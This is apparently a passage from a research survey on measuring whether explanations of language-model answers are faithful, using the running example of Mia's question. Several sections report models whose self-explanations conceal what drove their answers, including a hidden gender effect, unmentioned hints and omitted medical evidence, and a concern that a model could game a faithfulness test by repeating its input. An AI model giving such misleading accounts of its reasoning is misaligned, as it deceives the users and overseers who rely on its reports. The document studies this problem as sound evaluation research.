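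Adding a sentence that contradicts an unstated fact can reveal whether the model relies on that fact, which deleting words can't do. Suppose the question now begins "In Mia's town, restaurants give free meals to anyone who asks", and the probability of "friend's house" falls from 0.80 to 0.30. A control sentence, "In Mia's town, restaurants close at ten", lowers it only to 0.78 (the figures are invented). The difference of 0.48 suggests that the price of a meal affects the answer, and that mentioning restaurants does not. A further check is to add that Mia has plenty of money, which should make the free meals matter much less.

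This is still indirect evidence about the original answer. It shows that the model takes prices into account when someone mentions them, but the model might have answered the original question from a familiar association between having no money and turning to friends. Someone also has to think of the missing fact before testing it, and ECQA helps by listing an average of 6.3 facts per question.

Latcinnik and Berant (2020), in *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*, tried to make a model write down the missing knowledge. They trained one model to turn each question into a few words, and a simple classifier to choose the option most similar to those words. Because the classifier never saw the question, its choice had to come from the words. The best version answered 58.0 per cent of CommonsenseQA validation questions correctly, compared with 71.0 per cent for an ordinary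 model that read the question and options together. This approach gives readers an intermediate step they can inspect, but it creates a new and weaker model instead of explaining an existing one.

### Overlap with human highlights

Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing an explanation's top words with the words a person highlighted. If H is the person's set and E is the explanation's set, their overlap is the intersection over union:

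IOU(H, E) = |H ∩ E| / |H ∪ E|

The top of the fraction counts the units in both sets, and the bottom counts the units in at least one. Suppose a person highlights "hungry" and "had no money" in the Mia question, so that H contains h and m:

| Explanation, E | Units in both sets | Units in either set | Overlap | Probability of "friend's house" with only E kept (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h, m | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
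| m | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| e, m | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The explanation with e and m accounts for the model's behaviour as well as the one with h and m, but it has the lowest overlap in the table. The incomplete explanation m has more overlap because it contains nothing that the person left out. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) object to using a single human explanation as the standard because people can justify the same decision in different ways.

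Even careful annotators disagree. *Learning to Explain* (2026) lists an agreement of 0.46 for HateXplain, a hate speech dataset with three annotators per example, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. CoS-E has one annotator per question, so nobody can calculate a similar figure or know how much a second annotator would overlap with the first.

Papers also use the name IOU for a more forgiving score. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) counts a highlighted phrase as found if its overlap with a phrase in the explanation is above 0.5. By that rule, "no money" would count as finding "had no money" (an overlap of 0.67), but "money" would not (0.33).

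Overlap also needs a comparison with chance. CommonsenseQA questions average about 13 words. If a person highlights three of 13 words and a method picks three at random, their expected overlap is 0.15. If each picks four, the expected overlap is 0.20.

### An early study of LIME and model size

In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) used overlap to compare explanations of small and large models. They applied LIME to four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a relative of BERT. All four models had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but not on commonsense questions. The researchers explained each model's chosen option, correct or not, on 100 CoS-E questions and measured accuracy on the full validation set.

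| Model size | Comprehensiveness | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small (22 million parameters) | 0.304 | 0.233 | 0.331 |
| Small | 0.316 | 0.231 | 0.336 |
| Base | 0.356 | 0.235 | 0.359 |
| Large (304 million parameters) | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.378 |

Comprehensiveness, the fall in the answer's score when LIME's top words are missing, rose by about three standard errors from the smallest model to the largest, so the rise is probably real. It doesn't necessarily mean that LIME explains larger models better, because the score can fall further when a model gives its answer a higher probability to begin with. The size of the effect is also unclear. The text describes an average over three rationale lengths, but the formula adds the three falls. If 0.391 is a sum, the average fall was 0.13.

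Heyen and colleagues suggest that LIME's explanations are misaligned with the models' internal processes, because accuracy improved while overlap stayed flat. This assumes that a more accurate model relies more on the words people highlight. Overlap measures plausibility, so it can't test that assumption. A larger model could rely on different words from the ones people highlight, and LIME could report them correctly.

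The low accuracy weakens the inference further. Even the largest model got 62 per cent of the questions wrong, and the CoS-E highlights justify the right answers. Suppose LIME's overlap with the highlights were 0.40 whenever a model was right and 0.15 whenever it was wrong (invented figures). The average overlap would then rise from 0.233 for the smallest model to 0.245 for the largest. With 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.018, so the study would probably not have detected this rise. Detecting it at two standard errors would take about 900 questions.

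Low accuracy can't fully explain why overlap didn't rise with model size, because overlap didn't rise on e-SNLI either, where all four models were right at least 92 per cent of the time. But accuracy on e-SNLI improved by only 1.2 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, so there was again little reason to expect overlap to change. LIME's overlap on CoS-E was also not far above chance, so the lack of a rise there is very little evidence about whether LIME's explanations were faithful.

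### Few studies of newer models

Few newer studies run perturbation attributions on CommonsenseQA or ECQA, and no published study seems to do so with a current commercial model. The closest is *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025), which applied LIME to ECQA questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. It used 500 altered versions of each input, replacing removed tokens with padding, and scored tokens by their effect on the log probability of the model's output.

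They did this once for the model's answer and again for each of five explanations it wrote afterwards. The average rank correlation between the token scores for the answer and those for an explanation was 0.18 for the larger model and 0.22 for the smaller one. The larger model's correlation was almost the same for right and wrong answers. A correlation like this doesn't show whether either ranking is faithful. It also depends heavily on the attribution method. A gradient-based method gave 0.42 for the larger model, compared with 0.18 here.

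In the same study, the larger model answered 71.1 per cent of questions correctly in the software used for LIME but 66.5 per cent in the software used for gradients, although the weights were identical. Small technical choices can therefore change accuracy by about as much as the entire gain across the four DeBERTa models.

### Answering without the question

Language models can often choose the right option without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four models the options without the question, after a few worked examples in the same format. They used HellaSwag and two benchmarks of factual and scientific knowledge, ARC and MMLU. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 70B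 had an accuracy of 0.585, which was 0.33 above the baseline.

One possible reason is artefacts, accidental patterns that give the answer away. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may be enough to identify the correct one. Chizhov and colleagues found that the length of the endings is another clue. Llama 3.2 1B was right 72 per cent of the time when the correct ending was the longest, and 59 per cent otherwise.

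The other possible reason is that the model infers the missing question. Balepur and colleagues asked models to write a question that fit the options and then answer it, which gave roughly the same accuracy as showing the options alone. They examined 43 ARC items for which LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question and then chosen the correct option. In 42 per cent of these, its question had the same meaning as the original. This shows that the model can sometimes infer the question when asked to, but not that it does so unprompted.

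More recent reasoning models seem to do both. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes five strategies in the reasoning that models wrote when they were given only the options. Some models relied on shallow cues, while others recalled facts, compared the options' properties, looked for inaccuracies or guessed the hidden question. One researcher developed these categories by reading 180 pieces of reasoning.

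The two reasons affect an explanation of the question's words differently. If the model relies on artefacts, the words hardly matter, so a ranking of them will be mostly noise. If the model infers the question, the words and the options contain some of the same information. Suppose Mia's options were restaurant, soup kitchen, bakery, supermarket and friend's house. They all suggest food, so deleting both signs of hunger might change nothing even if the model normally uses them. This is the same problem that h and e cause for leave-one-out, except that the second source of information is now in the options.

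A fluent edit to the question can help show whether a model chooses an answer by its style or only fills in missing information. If "had no money" becomes "had plenty of money", a model that relies on style should keep its answer, while one that was only filling in missing information should switch, because the question now contradicts the information it filled in.

The first row of the Mia table, which keeps none of the facts, is close to an options-only test. If its value were 0.60 instead of 0.20, the three facts together would add only 0.20, and their Shapley values would sum to that amount.

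On HellaSwag, the question's words may often explain little of a model's prediction. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the description or replaced it with meaningless filler, about 68 per cent of predictions stayed the same, though the probabilities behind them may still have changed. CommonsenseQA's shared options should make guessing harder, but Balepur and colleagues did not test that benchmark, so an evaluator should run their test on it rather than assume this.

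### High scores and memorized questions

CommonsenseQA has probably stopped being a useful measure of progress for the strongest models. In 2018, BERT-large scored 55.9 per cent, while people scored 88.9 per cent on a sample of 100 questions. In the 2024 study by Palta and colleagues, GPT-4 matched the official answer 84.3 per cent of the time, and the majority vote of human annotators did so 87.4 per cent of the time. On the questions without a disputed label, the figures were 92.0 and 92.6 per cent. The leading models of late 2026 seem to have no published scores, but they are far more capable than GPT-4, so the answers they still get marked wrong may mostly reflect faulty labels.

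Faithfulness can still be tested when a model scores highly, because the test uses the model's answers rather than the correct ones. But a model that is almost certain of every answer is harder to study by deleting parts of its input. If an edit lowers a probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the fall is only 0.009, although the odds against the answer become about ten times as high. Log-odds can show this change if the service returns probabilities, but it is usually too small to detect by counting answers in 100 replies.

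Memorization is a further concern, because CommonsenseQA and both sets of human explanations have been public for years. No study seems to have measured how memorized commonsense questions affect attribution scores. The nearest evidence comes from Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), who, in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, blanked out one long word in each of 513 MMLU questions and asked six models to supply it. On average, the models restored the exact word 47.4 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored zero, and the other five averaged 57 per cent.

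Reddy M and Karmakar treat these results as strong evidence of memorization, and compare them with a chance rate of nearly zero for guessing a random word. That comparison overstates the evidence, because context often reveals a missing word. Anyone could complete "Mia couldn't pay because she had no ____" without having seen it before. For perturbation methods, however, it makes little difference whether the model memorized the word or inferred it. If the model can restore the word, deleting it hasn't removed the information, and the word's attribution score will be too low.

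The same researchers had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions so that they referred to key things indirectly. Average accuracy fell from 61.5 to 54.5 per cent, though GPT-4o's own accuracy hardly changed. The drop could have occurred because models had memorized the original wording, because the reworded questions were harder, or because the rewrites contained errors.

A memorized answer could distort an explanation. After a deletion, the remaining words may still identify the question, so every word appears unimportant. An unusual name may also get a high score because it helps the model recognize the question, although it has nothing to do with the answer. Even so, an unchanged answer shows that the missing words weren't necessary, and an edit that should reverse the answer can show whether the model is responding to the question at all. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore go a little too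 far in considering perturbation tests unreliable for language models. One of their reasons is that a model may fall back on internal knowledge when words disappear.

### A sound design

An evaluation could use 100 CommonsenseQA validation questions and 100 new questions in the same format that have never been online. Both sets should include many questions in which one option has to meet several conditions, because these resemble Mia's. Talmor and colleagues found such conditions in 23 of 100 questions they analysed, and BERT-large got only 23.8 per cent of those right. If deletions have much smaller effects on the public questions than on the new ones, memorization is one possible cause.

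Several people should answer each question before the model does, so that evaluators can remove ambiguous ones. Automated tools can help with this screening. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses language models to flag contamination, shortcuts and writing errors, and the BenCheck package from Chizhov and colleagues checks a benchmark's statistics and how models behave on it.

Next, the evaluators should run the model on the answer options alone, rotating the options through every position. If the model's answer is nearly as probable without the question, the evaluators should set that item aside and report how many items they removed. The rest of the evaluation then covers only questions whose text makes a difference to the model's answer.

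For each remaining question, the evaluators explain the answer the model gave. Each question has six phrases, so they can test deleting each phrase alone and each pair of phrases, then choose the pair whose deletion has the largest effect. Someone who hasn't seen the scores then writes fluent edits for the chosen pair and for three other pairs picked at random, to test the choice without relying on deletions again.

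| Purpose | Wordings per question |
|---|---|
| Options alone | 1 |
| Full question, single deletions and pairs of deletions | 22 |
| Two fluent edits for each of four pairs | 8 |
| A sentence contradicting an unstated fact, and a neutral control | 2 |
| Total | 33 |

If the explanations were no better than random, the chosen pair would have the largest effect under fluent edits in about a quarter of the questions, or 50 out of 200. The standard error is about six questions, so a count of 63 or more would be good evidence that the explanations identify phrases that matter.

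Evaluators should test plausibility separately by asking three people to independently highlight the words that support the model's answer, with the option to highlight nothing. They can then measure how much the explanation overlaps with these highlights, and compare that to how much the people's highlights overlap with each other and with randomly chosen words. They should report results for right and wrong answers separately, because people may find it hard to justify a wrong answer.

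With 100 replies per wording, 200 questions would take 660,000 requests and cost about $6,600 at the output price used earlier. If the model returns probabilities and answers without reasoning first, the test would take only 6,600 requests, plus the extra ones for rotating the options.

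## Checking a model's own stated reasons by changing the question

A self-explanation is the set of reasons a model gives for its own answer. If asked why it chose the friend's house, the invented model might reply, "Mia can't afford a restaurant, and a friend would give her something to eat." Getting this explanation takes one extra request, and it can include factors that the question leaves out, such as the price of a meal. But the model generates it in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the stated reasons determined the answer. An outsider can test them by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes as those reasons would predict.

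### The counterfactual test

Atanasova and colleagues proposed a simple version, the counterfactual test, in 2023:

1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Insert a random adjective before a noun, or a random adverb before a verb.
3. Put the new question to the model in a fresh conversation, and collect its answer and explanation.
4. If the answer has changed, look for the inserted word in the explanation. If it isn't there, count the explanation as unfaithful.

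Suppose the insertion turns "had no money" into "had no foreign money", and the model switches to the restaurant. The explanation "She is hungry, and restaurants serve food" fails the test because it leaves out "foreign", the word that changed the answer.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, describe a case in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had to judge whether a man sweeping the ground was outdoors. The text also mentioned someone entering a building. When the researchers changed this to a "greyish" building, the probability that the model gave to "outdoors" rose from 0.2 to 93.8 per cent. Its explanation mentioned only the sweeping, so few readers would have suspected that "greyish" mattered without seeing the results for both versions.

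The test can be too harsh because it looks for the inserted word rather than the idea. Siegel and colleagues accept other forms of that word, but an explanation that Mia "still has local currency" would fail even though it takes "foreign" into account. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, also object that the test grades the explanation of the altered question, which may not reflect how faithfully the model explains the original.

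Chance can produce false failures too, because sampled replies to the same question vary. Siegel and colleagues avoided this by having each model always choose its most likely next token. If a service doesn't allow that setting, an outsider can compare the most common answers over many replies.

A model can also pass the test without explaining anything if it repeats the whole question in every explanation, because it then always mentions the inserted word.

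### Counting the words that didn't matter

Siegel and colleagues had dealt with this loophole in a 2024 paper by including insertions that had little or no effect. A useful explanation should mention influential words more often than other words. Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) records two numbers for each insertion:

- E is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't.
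- I is the total variation distance between the answer probabilities before and after the insertion, which is half the sum of the absolute changes.

If inserting "foreign" moved 0.50 of probability from the friend's house to the restaurant and didn't change the probabilities of the other options, the value of I would be 0.50. The CCT score is the Pearson correlation between E and I across all insertions.

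The CCT needs token probabilities. Its text-only version, phi-CCT, sets I to 1 if the model's answer changes and to 0 otherwise. In an invented case with 1,000 insertions, the counts are:

| | Word mentioned | Word not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | a = 30 | b = 20 | 50 |
| Answer unchanged | c = 190 | d = 760 | 950 |

The correlation between two yes-or-no variables is the phi coefficient:

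φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here the hit rate is 30/50 = 0.60, the false-alarm rate is 190/950 = 0.20, and φ is about 0.21. The original counterfactual test measures only the hit rate. A model that repeats the question has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1, so its explanations don't show which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues prove that if a model's mentions are unrelated to the effects of the insertions, its expected score on either correlational test can't be above zero.

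The value of φ also depends on how long the explanations are and how often the insertions change the answer. Suppose the same model gives shorter explanations on request, with a hit rate of 0.30 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02:

| Explanations (invented) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | φ if 5% of insertions change the answer | φ if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
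| Shorter | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The shorter explanations look better when few insertions matter, because false alarms then far outnumber hits. The longer ones look better when the mix is even, although neither style has changed. It is therefore hard to compare φ between studies that used different insertions.

Siegel and colleagues propose a measure called F-AUROC to avoid this problem. They ask for explanations at five length settings, plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each, and calculate the area under the outer boundary of the points. A score of 0.5 means the explanations carry no information, and 1 is perfect. The two invented styles together score about 0.72, whatever the mix of insertions.

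### Larger models do better

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, 41 of them instruction-tuned (trained to follow users' requests) and 34 only pretrained. The open models had between 500 million and 72 billion parameters. The three datasets were e-SNLI, the commonsense questions of ECQA, and ComVE, where a model must pick which of two sentences violates common sense. The researchers kept only the most natural-sounding 5 per cent of the altered texts and used 20,000 insertions per dataset, about nine for each ECQA test question.

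Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores, and every measure of faithfulness rose with task accuracy. Instruction tuning made it possible to control the length of explanations, but this mostly raised or lowered hits and false alarms together, without clearly giving more hits for the same number of false alarms.

The text-only test, phi-CCT, worked almost as well as CCT, which uses probabilities. Across models, datasets and prompts, phi-CCT accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in CCT scores, while the original counterfactual test accounted for only 9 per cent. But random insertions are inefficient. On ComVE, only 1.4 per cent of them changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so its hit rate depended on about 280 of the 20,000 insertions.

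The trend with size is encouraging for ordinary questions, but it may not hold when the real reason for an answer would be embarrassing to state. An accurate model answering a commonsense question probably relies on the same words that a sensible person would mention, so a plausible explanation will usually be faithful too. Siegel and colleagues make this point and suggest testing models that have an incentive to hide how they decided.

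Planted hints come closer to such a test. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) adds a hint that points to a randomly chosen option and counts how often the model's explanation mentions the hint when the model switches to that option. It cites earlier findings that models often follow a hint without mentioning it. This test may be becoming less useful, however, because the strongest models are more resistant to such biases, according to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. If a model rarely follows the hints, there are few explanations to grade.

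### Changing whole concepts

Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

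Their method looks for such gaps systematically:

1. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and writes edited versions that remove or replace one concept at a time.
2. The model under study answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
3. The causal effect of a concept is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the edited and original questions, Σ P′(y) ln(P′(y) / P(y)), where P′ and P are the probabilities of answer y after and before the edit.
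4. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason, according to GPT-4o.
5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two effects across the question's concepts.

In the Mia question, "hungry" and "had not eaten all day" would probably count as one concept. Removing both phrases gives an effect of 1.03 if the model then gives all five options equal probability. Removing "had no money" gives an effect of 1.37 if the probability of "restaurant" rises from 0.12 to 0.82 and those of the three unlikely options stay the same. Treating hunger as one concept avoids the mistake that leave-one-out makes by deleting the two phrases separately.

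The correlation can still be high when the explanations have a serious omission. Suppose money has a larger effect than hunger, and every explanation mentions money but none mentions hunger. With only these two concepts, the correlation is 1.

Fifty replies give only a rough estimate of each effect, so Matton and colleagues use a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates the effects for all questions together. It assumes that concepts in the same category, such as identity, have effects of similar size in a dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction. Noisy estimates therefore move towards what is typical for their category. A second hierarchical model does the same for the faithfulness scores. Estimating across questions reduces the number of requests needed, but it could understate a bias that affects only one question.

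The researchers used 30 questions from a social-bias benchmark and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets show 90 per cent credible intervals:

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest model, scores highest on both. That seems to conflict with the trend Siegel and colleagues found, but the intervals overlap so much that other questions could easily change the order.

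The individual cases are more informative than the scores. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks who is "generally incompetent". All three models nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and the GPT models' explanations cited the question's ambiguity. But when Matton and colleagues removed the references to the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The question was no less ambiguous, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to the models' caution. The researchers attribute this caution to safety training, which the explanations never mentioned.

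Claude's score of 0.45 on the same question means very little. Each of the three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on its answers, so the correlation depends on differences lost in rounding and on information from the other questions that the hierarchical model uses in its estimates.

On a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, the concept with the largest effect (0.32). They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor who read these explanations would be misled about which evidence had affected the model's answer. However, GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when it edited the questions, so anyone who relies on a case like this should read the edited question first.

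### Contradicting the explanation

Deletion can't test an explanation that rests on an unstated fact, such as that restaurants charge for meals. *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such explanations by contradicting them. In an example from an earlier version (2024), a model was asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. It answered no, and the explanation was that similar poles push each other away. When the question began by stating that similar poles pull each other closer, the model answered yes.

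If ¬E is a statement that contradicts explanation E, the score is:

score(E) = v(question) − v(question with ¬E added)

In the Mia example from the previous section, adding that restaurants give free meals lowered the probability of "friend's house" from 0.80 to 0.30. The explanation "restaurants charge for meals" therefore scores 0.50.

FaithLM then revises the explanation to improve it. A separate explaining model writes a first explanation and its opposite, and the method scores the explanation. The explaining model is then given all the earlier attempts with their scores and writes another. This repeats until the opposite of an explanation changes the answer or the attempts run out. A similar loop improves the prompt used to generate explanations.

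In the 2024 version, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 explained the answers of two small models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, on tasks that included 500 questions each from ECQA and COPA. After 20 rounds, the explanations scored well above those from a simple request or from step-by-step reasoning. They also resembled ECQA's human explanations more closely, which is evidence that they are plausible. Chuang and colleagues reported the same pattern with multiple models in 2026.

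A high score shows that the model responds to the contradiction, but not necessarily that it used the original explanation. Suppose the explanation is "A friend's house is where Mia would go." Its opposite, "A friend's house is not where Mia would go", might lower the answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.02 (an invented figure), giving a high score of 0.78. Yet the explanation only restates the answer. Searching for high-scoring explanations could favour such statements, and if a model follows whatever its prompt states, almost any explanation whose opposite points to another option would score well. It would help to reject explanations that name the answer, and to check how much the probability changes when the prompt contradicts a relevant fact that the explanation didn't use.

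An explanation found by search needs a different test from the one that guided the search. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* proposes training models to do well on these measures, and such models also need a test they weren't trained on. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for passing the original counterfactual test could learn to repeat its entire input.

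### Asking a model what would change its answer

A model can also explain itself by editing the question so that its answer would change. To check the explanation, someone only has to send the edited question back to the model. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested this with seven open models and six datasets in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, and they specified the new answer that each edit should produce.

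In one example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed one weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When it was given the revised problem, it answered 26.

Success depended heavily on the task. With a simple prompt, the edits produced the intended answer 42 to 99 per cent of the time on sentences from film reviews, but only 0 to 13 per cent of the time on school mathematics. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results, there are 18 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same developer. The larger model did better in 12, the smaller did better in five, and one was a tie. They nevertheless write that smaller models tended to do better.

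The model has to answer the edited question in a fresh conversation. On the mathematics problems, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model never gave the intended answer in a fresh conversation, but gave it 86 per cent of the time when it could still see the request for that answer. With the request visible, it was probably copying the answer instead of solving the problem.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect of size. The study tested ten Llama and Qwen models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and a two-answer version of e-SNLI. On the reviews, the share of edits that changed the model's answer rose from 4 per cent for the smallest Llama model to 89 per cent for the largest. Across all the tests, each doubling of size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

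They also tried having the model list the important words first and then edit only those. This usually produced smaller edits that overlapped more with the words people had marked. The effect on faithfulness was mixed, although Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the edits became less faithful. The edits changed the model's answer more often than those from the simple prompt in 11 of 20 comparisons and less often in nine. Those nine include all six comparisons for Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters, so the extra step seems to hurt mainly the models that were already good at the task.

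A model may write a successful edit without using any information about itself. For example, changing "dull" to "engaging" in a film review would change the answer of almost any competent model. A useful control would have a different model write the edits. If those edits worked just as often, the first model's success would show only that it can interpret film reviews.

A better test is whether the model can find the smallest change that would switch its answer. Suppose the invented model switches from the friend's house to the restaurant once Mia has at least $8. A claim that $100 would change its answer is true but far from that threshold, while a claim that $5 would is closer but false. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found this trade-off in models' own edits. By default, the models made valid but trivial edits. They did not spontaneously try to predict their own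 answers, and prompting them to do so did not significantly improve the results.

### Consistency and faithfulness

In 2024, Parcalabescu and Frank argued that tests like these measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. The tests compare a model's explanations with its answers, which are both outputs, so they don't show whether an explanation describes the process inside the model that produced the answer.

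Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares what the answer and the explanation each depend on:

1. Compute Shapley values for the effect of each input token on the answer.
2. Do the same for each token of the explanation, and average the results.
3. Compare the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and −1 if they are exact opposites.

For Mia, the answer's Shapley values are 0.067 for h, 0.067 for e and 0.467 for m. If the explanation's values were in the invented proportions 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50, the similarity would be 0.83.

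CC-SHAP measures what influenced the explanation but doesn't take its meaning into account. "Her hunger had nothing to do with it" probably depends on the word "hungry" as much as "She was hungry" does, so the two could get similar scores even though they contradict each other. The measure also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial models. Parcalabescu and Frank present it as a finer measure of self-consistency, so their own objection applies to it too.

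According to Siegel and colleagues, Parcalabescu and Frank also emphasize token probabilities as a way to distinguish tests of faithfulness from tests of self-consistency. But phi-CCT, which leaves out the probabilities, gave nearly the same results as the CCT, which is evidence against relying on that distinction. Testing the process that produces an answer requires access to the model's internals. In activation patching, for example, researchers copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another to see which ones affect the answer.

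The objection is right about the model's internal process, but inconsistency is still strong evidence about its behaviour. If swapping the genders in a question reverses a model's choice of nurse, the model's explanation that gender made no difference is false, whatever happened inside the model. Passing such a test is weaker evidence, because the test covers only the changes that someone thought to try.

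Self-explanations can also be useful without being entirely accurate. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures whether they help a separate predictor, usually another model, forecast answers to related questions. The predictor sees the original answer with or without its explanation, and the gain in accuracy measures how much the explanation helps. The explanations helped across 18 proprietary and open models. In the Mia example, a predictor that reads "she can't afford a restaurant" is more likely to guess what the model will answer when the next hungry character has a full wallet.

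## Using one method, or one explanation, across different models

Someone who has explained one model's answers will often want to reuse the work on a newer or more expensive model. Calling a method "model-agnostic" can suggest that this is safe, but the term blurs three claims:

- The method runs on any model.
- It is equally faithful on every model.
- An explanation computed on one model also holds for another.

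Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values need only a number for each altered question, so they work on any system that answers questions. The claims about faithfulness and reusing explanations depend on how particular models behave, so only experiments can support them.

### What still has to be adapted

Even a method that runs on any model needs some adjustment for each one:

| What differs | What can go wrong |
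|---|---|
| Prompt format | A chat model expects a conversation, while a model without chat training simply continues a text, so the same prompt may work badly for one of them |
| Mask token | A mask that suits BERT may not suit a chat model |
| Form of the answer | One model replies "B", another "Friend's house, because…", and a simple parser may count the second reply as a changed answer |
| Available scores | One service returns probabilities and another only text |
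| Reasoning | One model answers at once and another reasons first |

Explanations of two models should use the same kind of score, or they may differ for reasons unrelated to the models. In the Mia example, the Shapley value of "hungry" is 0.067 when the score is a probability and zero when it is a log probability. Someone who used probabilities for one model and log probabilities for the other could conclude that only one of them relied on the word, even if the two models were identical.

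### The same method can work better on one model than another

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied LIME and Kernel SHAP to 12 language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, seven Qwen 2.5 models and two Llama 3.1 models. The inputs were 2,210 sentences from film reviews, 1,321 MMLU questions in five school subjects and 200 items from Natural Questions, each with 1,000 altered versions. They measured fidelity as the share of altered inputs for which the surrogate predicts the model's answer.

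With the same settings, Kernel SHAP's surrogates predicted 85 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model's answers on the film reviews, but only 60 per cent of the 1.5-billion-parameter version's. Surrogates fitted to Llama 3.1 70B predicted the smaller Qwen model's answers better, at 76 per cent, than surrogates fitted to that model itself. A model's own explanation is therefore not always a good standard for judging others.

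These figures measure fidelity, but results on faithfulness tests also vary between models, as the win rates in the ICE study did.

An older study, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), found that explanation methods also agree with each other less on some models. It compared a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, with DistilBERT, a small model that uses the transformer architecture behind most current language models. On long film reviews, the rank correlation between LIME and Integrated Gradients was 0.65 for the recurrent network and 0.11 for DistilBERT. At least one method must therefore have ranked words differently on the transformer, but a low correlation doesn't show which was less faithful. It may not even mean that the explanations look different. In one of the paper's examples, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically",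 yet their average correlation was 0.01 because they ordered the other words differently.

### Borrowing explanations from a cheaper model

A proxy model is a cheaper model whose explanations are used in place of an expensive model's. Liu and colleagues developed a procedure for using proxies because LIME and Kernel SHAP need so many requests. They estimate that explaining 50 inputs, with 1,000 altered versions of each, would cost more than $100 with GPT-4o. Their proxies are small open models that can run on a single consumer graphics card.

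Before using a proxy for a task, they test whether its explanations work well enough on average:

1. Draw an input to which both models give the same answer.
2. Compute one explanation from the proxy and one from the expensive model.
3. Measure how well each explanation predicts the expensive model's answers to altered versions of the input. Call these fidelities q_proxy and q_own.
4. Calculate d = q_proxy − 0.9 × q_own. A positive value means that the proxy's explanation has more than 90 per cent of the fidelity of the expensive model's own.
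5. Repeat with more inputs, and after each one calculate a 99 per cent confidence interval for the average of d:

d̄ ± t × s / √n

Here d̄ is the average of d so far, s is the standard deviation of d, n is the number of inputs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. The proxy passes if the whole interval is above zero. It fails if the whole interval is below zero, or if the interval still includes zero after 50 inputs.

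As an invented example, suppose the average fidelity is 0.82 for the proxy and 0.88 for the expensive model, which makes d̄ 0.028. If s is 0.05, the proxy passes after about 25 inputs. If s is 0.08, even 50 inputs are too few, and the test rejects a proxy that is probably good enough.

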